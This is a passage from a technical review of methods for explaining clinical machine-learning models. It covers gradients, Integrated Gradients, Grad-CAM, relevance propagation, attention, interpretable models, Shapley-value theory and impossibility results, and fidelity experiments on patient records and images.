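The reference version can explain a converted output, including the model's error if the outcomes are known. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain the errors of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained the model on one year of data and simulated three years of use. The error attributed to general anaesthesia spiked soon after the simulated launch, and they traced the spike to a temporary, unnoticed configuration problem in the hospital's record system.

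### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A neural network has gradients instead of a tree's splits and leaves. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. In a linear model, this is the input's weight. In a network, one backward pass through the layers computes the gradients for all inputs, whether they are 40 laboratory values or 50,000 pixels.

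Gradients are useless for trees, whose output is flat between splits. They can also fail on neural networks, because a network's output may level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, which suggests that the input is irrelevant, even though it is the only reason the output is 1. The same could happen in a sepsis network when lactate is far above the level at which the predicted risk stops rising. The most abnormal value in the record would then get a score of zero, because a small change in lactate would not change the prediction.

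Integrated Gradients, which the same paper introduced, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the patient's input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output.

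This illustrates a property called completeness, which says that the attributions always sum to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues say usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. Completeness provides a check on the approximation that takes little extra computation. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the software needs more steps.

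Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output at the baseline, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. Take a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and a patient with values of 1 and 3. The first input is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's values, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

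The baseline matters as much here as reference data do for KernelSHAP. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, for which most networks output a score near zero. But in a chest radiograph, black means air. The formula multiplies each pixel's integral by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a very dark pixel gets an attribution close to zero however strongly the network responds to it. A collapsed lung shows up as an unusually dark area, so a black baseline would tend to hide the pixels that a radiologist would point to. For patient records, a baseline of zero would mean a blood pressure of zero, so an auditor has to choose a reference patient instead.

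### Grad-CAM

Integrated Gradients scores every pixel, and the resulting map of a scan can look like scattered noise. Grad-CAM scores regions instead. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which convert an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image some learned pattern appears. For a network that detects pneumonia, the method has five steps:

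1. Run the radiograph through the network and take its score for pneumonia.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get a single weight for that map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and set negative cells to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the radiograph and lay it over the image in colour.

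Steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr)$$

where $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. All this takes one pass forward through the network and part of a pass back, which makes Grad-CAM far cheaper than covering the image patch by patch.

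Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed from the last convolutional layer, which has a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that grid was 14 by 14 cells. On a radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell would cover 2.5 cm, so a 1 cm nodule could fall in the same cell as part of a rib. Enlarging the map smooths its edges but adds no detail to the original 196 values. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers were worse at separating classes.

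Setting negative cells to zero removes evidence against the diagnosis, so a region that lowered the pneumonia score looks the same as one that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on purpose, because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. Software also usually rescales each map so that its strongest point has full colour. A patient with a score of 0.51 and one with 0.99 can therefore both get a bright red spot, because Grad-CAM has no property like completeness to tie the colours to the score.

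Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Most versions add a class token, which represents no part of the image and collects information for the final prediction. To apply Grad-CAM, the analyst must choose other activations to replace the feature maps, drop the class token, average the gradients over the patches and arrange the results to match the patches' positions in the image. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid. This grid is less trustworthy than it looks because each layer mixes information between patches. By the last layers, a token may contain as much information about the rest of the image as about its own patch.

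*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer from which Grad-CAM could take its activations. It also examines 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers, most of which did not fully describe how they had adapted it.

Where Grad-CAM takes its activations can determine whether the map is blank. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes taking patch activations from the very end of the last layer. That works if the network averages its patches to make a prediction. If it predicts from the class token alone, as the original vision transformer does, the patches can no longer affect the score at that point, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Grad-CAM's performance relative to other methods also depends on the network. *A Benchmark Study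 on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, ranked it first of 11 methods on medical images for one vision transformer but fourth for a convolutional network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then divides those shares among the layer before that, until it reaches the inputs. Martin, Townend and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, name it as an option for brain scans, where a researcher may need a value for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The basic rule is

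$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has already received. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, they get 0.6 and 0.2. Apart from the constant terms in each layer, nothing is lost, so the total relevance stays equal to the output score all the way down.

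The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1 and they get relevance scores of 24 and −23.2. A common remedy is to add a small number, ε, to the denominator, which keeps the shares reasonable but loses some relevance at each layer. Analysts also choose among other rules for other kinds of layer, so "we used LRP" does not fully specify a method.

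*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LRP's ε rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient in networks that use ReLU units and have no constant terms. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP, unlike Integrated Gradients, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

### Attention weights

Transformers offer something that looks like a ready-made explanation. In each layer, an attention head builds a new version of every token by taking a weighted average over all the tokens:

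$$h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1$$

The vector $v_j$ holds information from token $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The network calculates these weights anyway, so software can use them to shade the words of a clinical note. Martin and colleagues say that transformers can count as interpretable for this reason.

However, a word's contribution also depends on the vector that the attention weight multiplies. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "septic" a weight of 0.1, but the vector for "the" would move the risk score by 0.1 and the vector for "septic" by 5. Then "the" contributes 0.09 and "septic" 0.5, even though the shading makes "the" look more important. Later layers change the result further. A standard vision transformer also has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 sets of weights to choose from or combine.

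The dispute over attention began with simpler networks. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word. Their tests included predicting diagnoses from hospital notes. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to say that the original weights were the reason for the prediction.

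Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test was too easy to fail. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one text at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which did not show that any network would learn such weights in training. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. That is a fair point for a researcher looking for ideas about a model, but an auditor needs to know whether the highlighted words changed a particular patient's score. The simplest way to find out is to delete those words and run the model again, which requires only query access.

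### When the model is the explanation

A logistic regression needs no attribution algorithm, because its log odds are already a sum with one term per input. Anyone who can see the weights can work out each term. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, keeps the sum but replaces the straight lines with curves learned from data, and adds terms for some pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

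A hospital could plot the lactate curve to see what a lactate of 8, or any other value, adds to the model's output. The effect of having both high lactate and low pressure would have its own term, so it would not need to be split between the two. The explanation also requires no estimation, so it is faithful to the model by construction.

Inspecting the terms can reveal that a model is dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitted an earlier model of this type to pneumonia records and found that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent them home. With a model of this type, a developer can find such a term and edit or remove it.

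Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin argued that if an explanation always matched the black box model, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and a doctor cannot tell which. She also rejected the idea that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She wrote that the difference in accuracy often disappears with meaningful features and careful work on the data, and that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple.

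TreeSHAP's values always add up to the model's output, but that is too weak a requirement to answer the first argument. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses a TreeSHAP explanation that breaks down a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. The survey argues that users who get only these numbers have a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction, since they cannot tell where the 2.5 came from. An EBM would give a similar list, but each number would be a point on a curve that the user could inspect.

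A simple model can be transparent and still give a false picture of the disease. Lundberg and colleagues took real health survey data and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a logistic regression put increasing weight on irrelevant features to approximate the curve, while boosted trees continued to rely on the two real causes. Someone reading the regression's weights would have understood the model but drawn the wrong conclusions about risk. This is evidence against linear models more than against interpretable models in general, since an explainable boosting machine (EBM) could have fitted the curve.

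A model's size can also make it hard to interpret. A logistic regression with 333 inputs, the number in the kidney dataset, is interpretable in principle, but few clinicians would read it.

The evidence on accuracy depends on which interpretable model is compared. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees beat linear models on all three of their medical datasets. But Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction, and found no average difference in AUROC in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. Machine learning performed better only where the risk of bias was high. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, which combines single-feature curves with pairwise interactions, had an AUROC of 0.86, slightly above a random forest's 0.85.

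More recently, Qureshi and colleagues trained five kinds of model, including an EBM, random forests and boosted trees, on their four healthcare datasets. They chose to explain a random forest because it had the best average rank on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of true cases found. An average rank does not show how large the differences were, and a hospital might well give up half a percentage point for a model it can read. Epic's apparent gain from replacing logistic regression with boosted trees is much larger, but the AUROC figures for the two versions come from different studies and hospitals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the type of model.

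For patient records, a buyer can reasonably ask a vendor how an EBM performed on the same data, and treat a missing answer as a gap in the evidence for the product. Scans are harder to explain this way because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a curve for it would not be useful. Martin and colleagues point to ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples learned in training. A radiologist can see which example the network matched to a shadow on the scan, but still has to guess which similarities the match was based on.

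## What the mathematics lets an auditor conclude

An auditor who cannot inspect a model directly has to infer claims about it, such as "it does not use race", from attributions. Mathematical results show which of these inferences are safe and which can fail even when the software computes the attributions exactly.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers call Shapley values conditional (or observational) if the analyst fills in unknown features from patients who match on the known ones, and interventional if the analyst ignores the known ones. The two kinds differ only in $v(S)$:

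$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a random reference patient, $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown ones.

Take a model that reads only $x_1$, so $f(x)=x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. Half of all patients have 1 for both features and half have 0, so the mean is 0.5. For a patient with 1 for both:

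| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives interventional values of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional values are 0.25 each, because whichever feature comes first already reveals the other.

Now let $x_2$ record a patient's race and $x_1$ the district where the patient lives, in a city so segregated that the two always match. The interventional value for race is 0 because the model never reads the race column, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that race makes no difference to who gets an alert. The conditional value of 0.25 shows that scores differ by race, but not how the difference arises, since it would also be 0.25 if the model read race and ignored the district.

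The interventional values differ between those two models, but only because they are calculated by scoring patients whose race and district don't match. This city has no such patients, and the two models treat every real patient identically.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. When they added it to the features being explained, its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. To find a proxy for race this way, an auditor would have to add race to the features being explained if the model does not take it as an input. Chen and colleagues note other ways to find proxies, such as checking which inputs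 are correlated with the sensitive feature.

Researchers disagree about whether interventional or conditional values are the better general choice. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional ones depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs.

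Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they changed loan applicants' features to the average, one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional values. This was almost inevitable, since in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change from resetting a feature to its mean. In the second, more informative experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model, but interventional values did about as well on a model trained to spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional values took six hours to compute.

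An audit is about a particular model, so interventional values are the better default. The simplest way to find out whether scores differ by race is to compare them across patients of different races, which doesn't require attribution.

### Same outputs, same explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that if two models give the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Methods that only query the model satisfy it in principle because they use only the model's outputs, though in practice the reference data and random seed must also match. Integrated Gradients needs internal access but also satisfies it, because a gradient depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it. LRP fails this requirement because it replaces gradients with differences between activations,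 which do not combine across layers as gradients do. TreeSHAP also fails it if it uses training counts.

For TreeSHAP, take the earlier tree that predicts risk from lactate and blood pressure, and rebuild it to test pressure first. With the same 100 training patients, the patient with high lactate and low pressure gets these attributions:

| Version of TreeSHAP | Lactate | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
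| Training counts, tree tests lactate first | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Training counts, tree tests pressure first | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| All 100 patients as references, either tree | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The two trees give every patient the same score, but the feature ranked most important differs between them. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a similar pair of trees and shows that the training-count version can differ from both the interventional and the conditional values, no matter how much data there is.

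Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence on implementation as a defect. They argue that an attribution is defined as assigning credit for an output, and that this definition does not refer to implementation. A method that depends on implementation may be responding to unimportant aspects of the model. This is a practical problem for hospitals because a vendor could reorganise its software and change the stated reason for an alert without changing any scores.

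An attribution's dependence on a model's implementation can also be treated as information. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an attribution method could be defined as a function of the implementation, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that such attributions may carry information about a model's architecture. This could be useful to an auditor, who can never test every input. Two networks might give the same outputs on 10,000 test scans, one by responding to the lung and the other by responding to a marker that happens to be on the same scans. The networks are not equivalent, but after these tests the auditor could tell them apart only by looking inside them.

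The second argument is a good reason to inspect a model's internals, but a weaker defence of attribution methods that break the rule. Their attributions mix the model's mechanism with its behaviour and give no way to separate them. The order of splits in the rebuilt tree, for instance, has no effect on any patient. An auditor who wants to explain why the model gave a particular score should use an invariant method.

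### The impossibility theorem

An invariant method can still fail to answer the auditor's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

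Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a slightly higher lactate would raise or lower a patient's score, and has only the attribution to go on. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model in which the score falls, and specificity the chance of recognising one in which it rises, each for the worst case among the possible models. The theorem says that for any rule the auditor might use,

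$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "it falls" scores 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

An example with one feature, lactate, shows why. Two models both give a risk of 0.30 at the patient's lactate of 4. As lactate increases from 3 to 5, risk rises in the first model and falls in the second. Outside that range, the curves can take any shape that makes each model's average risk over the reference patients 0.10. Completeness then requires both attributions to be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. This is a comparison with the reference patients, so the auditor cannot use it to determine how a small change in the patient's lactate would affect the risk. Linearity extends the construction to each feature in a model with several.

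The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and attributions give the right answer for them. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or Grad-CAM because they are not complete.

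The result applies equally to KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, so internal access makes no difference to it. The plain gradient does better on the narrow question of whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. It always shows this because it does not depend on reference data far from the patient.

People make the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

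A worst-case theorem does not show whether attributions work for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets came from patient care, so the experiments do not show how often attributions mislead in a hospital.

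### Asking the model directly

The auditor could simply have changed the lactate and queried the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works. To test whether a model responds to a feature, the auditor picks $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the patient's value, leaves the other features alone and checks whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then

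$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and $L=1$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. An auditor could not have answered this question with KernelSHAP, even though it uses far more queries.

Direct testing takes many more queries when features may matter only in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the same test needs roughly 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity of over 90% for a ten-pixel watermark on a radiograph, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The guarantee also depends on $L$, which an auditor cannot establish from a limited number of queries.

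Internal access helps an auditor test a tree model. The model's output jumps, so it has no $L$, but it can jump only at the thresholds in the model's splits. If the auditor can see that the model has 60 different lactate thresholds, 61 queries are enough to find a patient's score at every possible lactate value.

### Later results

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the limits to trees, anchors and counterfactual explanations. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that the score alone left open. This is a weak requirement, but SHAP doesn't meet it for decision trees of unlimited depth unless the user knows a limit on the depth. The same is true of anchors with a precision below 100%. A perfect anchor is always informative, because it identifies a region where the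 prediction is known.

SHAP also fails for additive models whose curves can have any number of steps. In an additive model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is the height of its curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average. That height is only one point on the curve, and the rest could have any shape. A hospital with an EBM should therefore ask for the curves themselves, not just a list of contributions for each patient.

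Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in the same settings. They count explanations as informative only if the user can rule out models with certainty, and they leave open what a large collection could show to be probable. Knowing the tree depth may not help much in practice either. A boosted model with 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree that could be up to 600 splits deep, so the depth limit excludes very few models.

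*The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP as a communication channel with limited capacity. If an explanation needs more information than the queries can provide, no method can recover it reliably, even if a simple and correct explanation exists. For example, picking out the 5 inputs that matter from 40 takes about 19 bits. If each noisy query provided a tenth of a bit, the method would need at least 190 queries.

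*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated and different models are equally good, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (here meaning that it ranks every pair of features) at once. Suppose a vendor retrains a kidney model, and the new version relies on urea where the old one relied on creatinine, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking has to change, a stable one has to stay the same, and a complete one cannot call the two features tied. So a hospital that sees a new top feature after an update cannot conclude that the model has become better or worse.

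### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have a more basic objection to Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever the other features are. Irrelevant features can still get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes/no features:

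| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with $x_1=x_2=1$, $x_1=1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four combinations of feature values are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning $x_1$ after $x_2$ lowers it from 1.25 to 1, a change of −0.25. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, which is 0, while that of $x_2$ is 0.25.

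This problem is common among small functions. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. But this happened for only about 10% of individual inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for only 0.16%. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that related problems can occur with any larger number of features.

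*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the objections that these examples are artificial and that Shapley values have several definitions. The choice of definition makes no difference in the two-feature example, because its features are independent and the interventional and conditional values are therefore the same. The objection that the examples are artificial is stronger, because a count over all possible functions is little evidence of how often the problem arises in trained clinical models, which are a tiny and unusual selection of those functions.

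A better reply is that relevance concerns what guarantees this patient's output, while the Shapley value concerns why that output differs from the average. $x_2$ affects the average because it matters for every patient with $x_1=0$. Chen and colleagues answered earlier critics similarly, arguing that each version of the Shapley value is meaningful in the right context. Even if this reply is right, the most important point for an auditor is that a Shapley value of zero does not mean that a feature had no influence, since here $x_1$ settled the output by itself.

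The critics have since proposed a repair. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change $v(S)$, so that features get credit for securing the prediction rather than for moving an average. In the example, $x_1$ then gets all the credit. Other groups have proposed different replacements, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) mentions one based on measures of voting power. For a risk score, the user also has to decide how much change counts as a different prediction, such as 5 points on the Epic scale.

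A logical guarantee over all possible inputs also covers patients who could not exist, so the explanation may list more conditions than any real patient requires. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) also finds that for structured data such as graphs and strings, an exactly sufficient explanation sometimes does not exist.

### Which questions have answers

| Question | What can answer it | What cannot |
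|---|---|---|
| Does the model read the race column? | Changing only that field can prove that it does; weights or splits can also prove that it does not | A conditional Shapley value, or an interventional value of zero |
| Do scores differ by race? | Stored scores and patients' recorded race | An interventional Shapley value for race |
| Would a lower lactate reduce this patient's score? | Querying the model with a lower lactate | The sign or size of a SHAP or Integrated Gradients attribution |
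| Why is this score above the reference average? | Interventional Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, which may divide the difference differently | A gradient at the patient's values |
| Which findings guarantee this alert? | A logical proof from the model's structure; Anchors gives an estimate | Shapley values in their usual form |
| How does the model compute the score internally? | Inspecting the weights and activations | Any method that only queries the model |

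An auditor needs different kinds of access to check whether a model uses race directly and whether another variable serves as a proxy for it. A tree model that never splits on race cannot be using the race column, and an auditor can confirm this from the model file without patient records. But the file cannot show whether the district column stands in for race in a particular city. To check that, the auditor needs the hospital's own records and may not need access to the model.

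## Comparative experiments on patient records, medical images and clinical text

Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* that model-agnostic methods often have lower fidelity and efficiency than methods that use a model's architecture. They offer this as background, without measurements, and most of the 30 studies they reviewed judged explanations by eye. Testing the claim requires applying both kinds of method to the same model and scoring the results. Researchers have done this for patient records and medical images, and have nearly done it for clinical text. They found that the choice of score matters as much as the choice of method.

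### Patient records

Qureshi and colleagues applied LIME and TreeSHAP to a random forest of 100 trees, which they trained separately on each of their four datasets. The smallest has 520 patients and 16 features, and the largest has 26,284 survey records and 24 features. They measured fidelity in two ways. Score fidelity compares the forest's probability $f(x_i)$ with the probability $g(x_i)$ that the explanation implies:

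$$\text{score fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\bigr)$$

For LIME, $g$ is the output of the fitted linear model, and for TreeSHAP it is the base value plus all the feature contributions. Decision fidelity is the share of patients for whom $f$ and $g$ lead to the same yes-or-no prediction. The last column of the table below shows how closely the two methods agreed on the ranking of the top features.

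| Dataset | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity | TreeSHAP score fidelity | TreeSHAP decision fidelity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 0.883 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes | 0.791 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.66 |

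On the retinopathy data, LIME's linear model agreed with the forest's decisions only slightly more than half the time, although its score fidelity was better than on the early diabetes data. The forest's own uncertainty probably explains this. It was only 68% accurate on retinopathy, so many of its probabilities were likely close to 0.5, where an error of 0.17 is enough to reverse the decision. If so, LIME is least reliable for borderline patients, whose doctors may find an explanation most useful.

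TreeSHAP's perfect scores are much less informative than they look. Qureshi and colleagues call them an expected property of using TreeSHAP on a forest, since the contributions always add up to the prediction. An explanation that gave the patient's age all the credit would also score 1.000, as would KernelSHAP, which needs only queries. The metric therefore distinguishes methods by whether their contributions must add up to the prediction, and does not measure whether internal access helps.

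Qureshi and colleagues compared how LIME and TreeSHAP ranked the most important features, averaging the rank correlation over the top two, three, four and five. A value of 1 means that the two methods put the features in the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. On breast cancer, LIME matched 98% of the forest's decisions, yet its rankings correlated with TreeSHAP's at only 0.16. Two explanations can both reproduce a prediction and still attribute it to different features. Many features in that dataset overlap, such as the area and perimeter of a cell nucleus, and the two methods may split the credit between them differently. Agreement also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.42 on breast cancer and 0.49 on retinopathy.

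A high correlation would not have shown that either ranking was right, because both methods could make the same mistake. A low correlation does not always mean that two methods disagree about a model. The study also reports negative correlations with TabNet, a neural network that selects features as it makes each prediction, but TabNet is a different model from the forest, and its rankings describe only its own predictions.

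To test robustness, Qureshi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input and totalled the changes in the attributions. The total change averaged 0.042 to 0.067 for LIME and 0.0002 to 0.013 for TreeSHAP. Much of this difference follows from how the methods work. If the noise doesn't push any value across a split, the version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts gives the same attributions. With its default settings, LIME depends only on the quartile of each value, so part of its instability may come from its random sampling, which would change the attributions even if the patient's record stayed the same. The study also added noise to coded categories, where such small changes have no medical meaning.

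Anchors was the least stable of the query-based methods in the features its rules used. On breast cancer, the rules for a patient before and after the noise had only 28% of their combined features in common. One published example probably contains a mistake or mixes two scales, because the original rule requires an age of 47.5 or less and the rule for the same patient after the noise requires an age above 58. Noise that small can't add ten years to a patient's age. On retinopathy, with a precision threshold of 0.95, Anchors produced rules that had 14 conditions on average and covered about 1% of patients, so a doctor could hardly use them as explanations.

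An auditor who has the model file for a forest should still prefer TreeSHAP because its values are exact, not because of these fidelity scores.

### How to score a heat map

A better test of faithfulness changes the input and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. For images, the most common test of this kind is deletion. The software removes parts of the image in the order of importance given by the heat map, and records the network's confidence after each removal. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, define it in a form that simplifies to

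$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\bigl(x\setminus\{\pi(1),\dots,\pi(i)\}\bigr)$$

where $\pi(1)$ is the most important part according to the map, $\pi(2)$ is the next and so on. A low score is good, because removing what matters should make confidence fall quickly.

Suppose a radiograph has three regions: a cloudy patch of lung, the heart and a rib. The network's confidence in pneumonia is 0.90. One map ranks the cloudy patch first, then the heart, then the rib. Removing the regions in that order lowers the confidence to 0.30, 0.20 and then 0.10, and the average of these, 0.20, is the map's deletion score. A second map ranks the regions in reverse, so the confidence falls to 0.85, 0.80 and then 0.10, for a score of 0.58.

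Insertion instead starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important parts first, so a higher score is better. If the network's confidence is 0.80 with only the cloudy patch and 0.85 once the heart is added, the first map scores 0.85, compared with 0.47 for the reverse order.

Both scores depend only on the order of the parts. Infidelity also tests the sizes of the attributions $\phi$. It adds a random disturbance $e$ to the image, predicts the change in output from the map and compares that with the actual change:

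$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{e}\Bigl[\bigl(e^{\top}\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-e))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

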